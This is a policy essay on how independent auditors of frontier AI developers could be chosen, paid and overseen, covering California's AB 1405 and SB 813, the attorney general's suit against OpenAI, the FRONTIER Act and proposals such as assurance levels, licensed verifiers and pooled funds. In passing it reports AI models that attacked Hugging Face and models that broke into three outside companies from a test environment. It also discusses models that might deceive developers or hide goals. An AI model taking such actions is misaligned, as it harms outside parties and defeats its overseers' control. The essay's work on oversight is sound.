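AB 1405 creates the register, and Newsom's order of 18 September told officials to have it working by 1 December 2027. From 1 January 2029, only a registered auditor may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a client if a financial or business tie would be expected to affect their judgement. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe the limits of each audit. The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register.

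The audit report must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. However, the report goes to the company, and the law's official digest does not mention a duty to publish it.

The bill's limit on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as it went through the legislature. The versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an early draft barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting these jobs only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

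The other law, SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. This bans payment for a favourable assessment, but an organisation could still feel pressure to please its client, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron even though its fees did not formally depend on a clean audit. The state must also convene working groups on standards, whose members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Newsom's order brought the deadline for the application rules and criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

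By its own terms, SB 813 does not require any developer to have an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but these two laws still allow developers to assess themselves. A stricter law, which Newsom signed the next day, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, 2026).

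A developer may still want an audit because, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This could encourage careful companies to hire good auditors, but it could also lead others to look for an easy standard, and a court might give the result more weight than it deserves.

These rules may soon change. On 16 November, officials and outside experts recommended compulsory safety standards and testing by licensed verifiers, who would give regulators their unredacted findings. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations are not binding and need new legislation. California's legislators return on 7 December.

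### What a subpoena produced from OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. He sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and had published its own report and an independent one. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

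If the complaint is right, the invited investigators from METR and Redwood got far more from OpenAI in a few weeks than the state got in two months. Like all evaluators, they had no power to compel disclosure, but OpenAI wanted their report and had no such reason to help a potential opponent in court. A judge can eventually order OpenAI to produce what it is holding back, but by then the models in question may be several generations old.

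According to news reports, the lawsuit claims public nuisance and unfair competition under laws much older than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public when it promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million per violation, and it would make the company answer for public assurances that it never put into a legal framework.

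### The federal bill and the Federal Trade Commission

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go further than the state laws by requiring independent audits of the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would also set national rules for incident reports and risk assessments, partly to avoid differing state laws.

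Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to judge whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A vague framework would count against the developer, because the auditor would assess whether the protocols are good enough as well as whether the company followed them. But the auditor would need a lot of discretion, since there is no agreed scientific way to measure that risk yet. The government would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act on gaps in a company's safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

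OpenAI backs the audit requirement but not the whole bill. The requirement is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills, including one with outside audits, had reached the House floor.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already using its consumer protection powers to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the White House accord (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and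 privacy policies. It also reportedly plans to question their top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

The FTC has no safety standard for AI models, so it would probably have to compare what a company told the public with what it did. It has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice. Even without SB 53, the same reasoning could apply to a safety framework, a blog post or a promise made at the White House. But the agency would have to show that the company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, which is easier with a definite promise than with a general assurance. The risk of FTC action therefore gives developers the same reason to write vaguely that California's law does.

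## Proposals for choosing, paying and overseeing AI auditors

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to undergo independent audits. Somebody would still have to decide how deep an audit must go, who chooses and pays the auditor, and who punishes auditors that do bad work. Researchers, evaluators and the head of Google DeepMind have proposed answers.

### Four levels of assurance

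Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), he launched it in January 2026 together with the paper on frontier AI auditing.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state how much confidence it supports, because a three-week test of one chatbot and a year-long audit inside the company could both conclude "we found no serious problems". They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The costs below are their estimates and are very uncertain.

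| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Tests of several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews across the company | Practice matches policy in the areas examined, if the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
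| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Every model, decision and relevant employee | Most concealment would have come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and short-notice inspections | The company is hiding nothing important, even if it has tried to | Several million dollars a year |

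An AAL-1 auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and asks staff in different departments how they actually make decisions. This can expose sloppiness or a company that reports only its best results, but the auditor could still miss a training run that nobody mentioned.

AAL-3 auditors would look for hidden training runs using compute accounting, which means checking whether a company's known activities account for all the computing power it used. The method resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium and has a similar weakness, which is that a gap in the accounts can have an innocent cause. If a company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its logs account for 93, the other seven might be a secret training run, or they might be the result of idle chips and poor records.

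Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged the best current practice to be at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

METR's 11-week study at Anthropic that autumn came close to AAL-2 in length and in access to data and employees. But it examined only how fast research was accelerating, while an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's safety practices. The levels measure the auditor's confidence, which readers may not share if the company has redacted most of the key evidence, as Anthropic did in this study.

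Keeping test questions secret from the developer can also protect the auditor's work, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on a trial arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Under Brundage's design, private auditors would apply criteria drawn from laws, international standards and companies' own commitments. An oversight body like the PCAOB would inspect their work and could revoke their credentials. How the auditors would be paid is less settled. The paper warns that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

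### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1, the standard that led SecureBio to disclose how little time it had with Astra, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as the standard is titled in full, requires that evaluators be free to choose their methods and that their pay not depend on the results. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts with each evaluation.

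The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator that breaks it may lose its reputation but not a licence. The evaluators also wrote the rules for their own conduct. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes that scientific journals closed long ago. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs or job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks about a job there, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own list of disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites,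 but the checklist would have missed them.

AEF-1 also has no express rule against a developer's competitor controlling its assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

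The missing questions matter less than Bak-Coleman suggests, because AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose any relevant conflicts as well as complete its checklist. But evaluators decide for themselves which conflicts are relevant, and specific questions about the past four years and about job offers would be easy to add.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, the forum published an open letter on the terms they would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

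1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns them, has other significant business with them or makes payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board directly. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only on specified grounds such as security and privacy.
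4. The company cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding survives them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the letter by October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The letter gives evaluators a common bargaining position, but developers can still pick an evaluator that will accept weaker terms. Accenture would fail the first condition because it is a large Anthropic customer. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce, signed two months after the letter, fall short of the fifth because OpenAI approves which employees the evaluators may speak to.

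### Why refusing fees is not enough

An evaluator could try to protect its independence by taking no money from AI companies, but it may still receive money from their employees. Transluce has never carried out a paid evaluation and received nothing from any developer itself in 2025. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

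Brundage and colleagues note that in other professions, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees can be enough to call the auditor's independence into question. Anthropic employees gave more than 30% of Transluce's funding. The donors are not the company, and nobody has shown that they asked for anything in return. But AI employees may hold most of their wealth in their employer's shares, so a report that hurt Anthropic's share price could leave these donors with less to give, even if none of them resented it.

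The donations could also make Transluce too harsh on OpenAI, which it is now assessing, because it received over five times as much from employees of OpenAI's main competitor as from OpenAI's own. The disclosure omits the number of donors behind the 32%, which would affect how much Transluce could lose by offending one of them. The total also covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so it excludes donations from former employees who still own shares.

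Transluce accepts no money that would give a donor editorial control, and it holds no shares in AI developers. Staff who have a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, cannot evaluate that developer's systems. These rules deal better with individuals' conflicts of interest than with those created by the organisation's need to raise next year's budget.

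The problem extends beyond Transluce. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the people who checked oil companies. These links do not show that any finding was wrong, and an evaluator that publishes its funding is easier to judge. But an evaluator that discloses its funding still depends on it, and ending that dependence requires another source of money.

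### Licensed verifiers and the danger of shopping

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must buy oversight from them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued for a version he calls "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the common design, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licensed independent verification organisations compete to certify developers against them. Supporters think that legislators know too little to write good technical rules, and that any rules they wrote would soon be out of date.

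Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knows about failures like those of summer 2026 only because the companies chose to report them. That summer, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody had noticed. Freedman and Hadfield are right about the disclosure, but a verifier could have found the break-ins sooner only with continuous access to the logs or a reason to search them.

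AI Frontiers mainly objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. Suppose five organisations hold licences and one of them would approve a weak safety framework. A developer free to choose could pick that one. If the government assigned verifiers at random, as Gujarat does with pollution auditors, the developer would have a 20% chance of getting it.

Developers have more reason to shop for a lenient verifier if its certificate has legal value. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. A lenient verifier's certificate could help as much as a strict one's unless the court looked closely at the work behind it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect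 AI companies than to protect people.

The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to recognise the leniency. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that this is difficult partly because an AI system can give different answers to the same question, so a single test proves little. If a second team gets a different result, that doesn't show that the first was lenient. Repeating a test many times helps with this problem, but not with disputes over whether the safeguards are good enough.

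### Making insurers carry the risk

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike a verifier, which keeps its fee even if it approves a dangerous company, an insurer may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire demanding assessors and charge careless developers more. Nuclear insurers already use INPO's evaluations in this way.

Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has promised to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and its policy covers $10 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $250 million a year on average and the insurer just $5 million. The insurer might reasonably decide that the safeguard was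 not worth checking.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risk today because they have no trusted outside assessments of it. Licensed verifiers could provide these assessments, with the insurer choosing the verifier. The developer would then have no direct control over the choice, but insurers competing for a large client might still be tempted to ask few questions after years without a disaster.

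### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July 2026. He wants a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and which regulates them under the SEC's supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal also modelled on FINRA. The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September left outside checks voluntary.

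With a single body, developers could not shop for a lenient auditor. But 30 days include only about 21 working days, and AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20. A check before release would also come too late for some risks, since at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing.

Nguyen and colleagues consider the FINRA model reasonable but think the proposal leaves the hardest questions unanswered. They liken industry funding to the arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but the public governors' interests can change. The body would also hold secrets from every leading developer, which would make it a prime target for spies. Allied governments might not accept the verdicts of an American body funded by industry.

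One proposal would divide the work according to who pays for it. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take money only from outside the industry. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

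Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring, because a test of one model soon goes out of date. This approach makes sense while the science is immature, but like Responsible Care's certification, it would not check outcomes.

Freedman and Hadfield prefer verifiers outside the companies to an industry-run body. Unlike the FINRA model, however, their system would let developers choose their verifier. The body in Hassabis's plan could be more independent than verifiers chosen by developers in a market if the government appointed most of its board and set its fee by law.

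### Pooled and public money

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion.

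An independent non-profit would run the fund and decide who qualified as an assessor, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. That would get the fund started quickly, but if contributions stayed voluntary, the companies could threaten to stop paying, as American accountants did with the Public Oversight Board in 2000.

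A compulsory levy would prevent this, and a government could also pay assessors from general taxation. Under either arrangement, assessors would no longer depend on developers or on donors with shares in AI companies, but they would depend on politicians, who have recently cut the PCAOB's budget. A levy fixed by law for several years would be safer than an annual grant, and an assessor with both public money and unrestricted donations could more easily keep working if it lost one of them.

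### Compliance models for AI security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, compares ways to make developers protect their systems from theft and misuse. It examines seven American compliance systems, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and describes four options for AI.

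- **Government standards.** A new institute in the Commerce Department would set security rules for high-risk developers, inspect their premises and try to break into their systems. It could suspend a company's operations.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers that wanted government customers would have to pass an outside security audit, and the government could withdraw their authorisation.
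- **Industry certification.** An industry consortium would run a voluntary programme with outside audits and a public register. It could decertify a company that broke the rules.
- **Self-regulation.** Companies would choose their own practices, with government help such as intelligence about threats.

Mitch and colleagues rate the first option highest for security and compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on companies. They rate self-regulation lowest for security and compliance, and as the lightest burden. Federal authorisation falls in the middle on all three, but it works only if developers want the government's business enough to accept its terms. Industry certification might produce weaker rules, though companies may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write.

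These ratings are expert judgements, and they concern security only. Auditors can more easily check whether an employee could copy a model without permission than whether the model might deceive its developers. A government might therefore start compulsory inspections with security, where it could write precise rules sooner.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who selects and pays the auditor | Who disciplines the auditor |
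|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 and the open letter | Evaluators | Developers select; donors or developers pay | Nobody with formal power |
| Brundage and colleagues | Standards bodies and other experts, under public oversight | Mostly developers, until another system replaces this | An oversight body |
| Licensed verifiers | The state sets outcomes; verifiers set technical standards | Developers | The state, through licences |
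| Compulsory insurance | Mainly insurers | Insurers, out of premiums | Insurers, which bear losses from bad assessments |
| FINRA-style body | The body | The body, with industry money | A federal regulator such as the SEC |
| Pooled fund | Experts from industry, universities and non-profits | The fund, with developers' money | The fund and accreditation bodies |
| RAND's government standards | Government | Government | Government |

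Developers can most easily bend an audit system to their own interests when they choose the auditor. A FINRA-style body or a pooled fund takes away that choice, but a developer that gained influence over whichever body ran the system would influence every audit. Evaluators have their own interests too. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write Brundage's paper, and their organisations could gain work if its recommendations became law. But they also know the subject better than almost anyone else outside the companies, so it makes more sense to bring other people into the drafting than to exclude them.

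Cost is a small obstacle for the largest developers. A $10 million contribution to the pooled fund would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimate of their cost. It could be a much larger obstacle for smaller companies, which is a reason to reserve the deepest audits for the most advanced developers.

Evaluators can use AEF-1 immediately, and a voluntary fund could start without new legislation. Licensing, compulsory insurance and government inspection would take longer because they require new laws and institutions, but they would bind companies that would rather not take part. It would be reasonable to use AEF-1 now and make independent selection and payment compulsory before developers and the auditors they choose become too close.

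Every design needs qualified people, and more funding would not supply them quickly. If five developers each needed a team of 20, the number INPO sends to one nuclear plant, they would need 100 specialists at once. Freedman and Hadfield say that evaluation groups, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource and say that it has increasingly moved into the AI companies. Both could be right, because many accountants can check whether managers followed a release procedure, but few people can tell whether a model has hidden goals.

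Strict conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage of auditors worse. A ban on auditing any company one has worked for in the past 48 months, the period *PNAS* uses for disclosing conflicts, would exclude many of the people who best understand that company's systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, so that they do not treat the work as a step towards a job at a developer.
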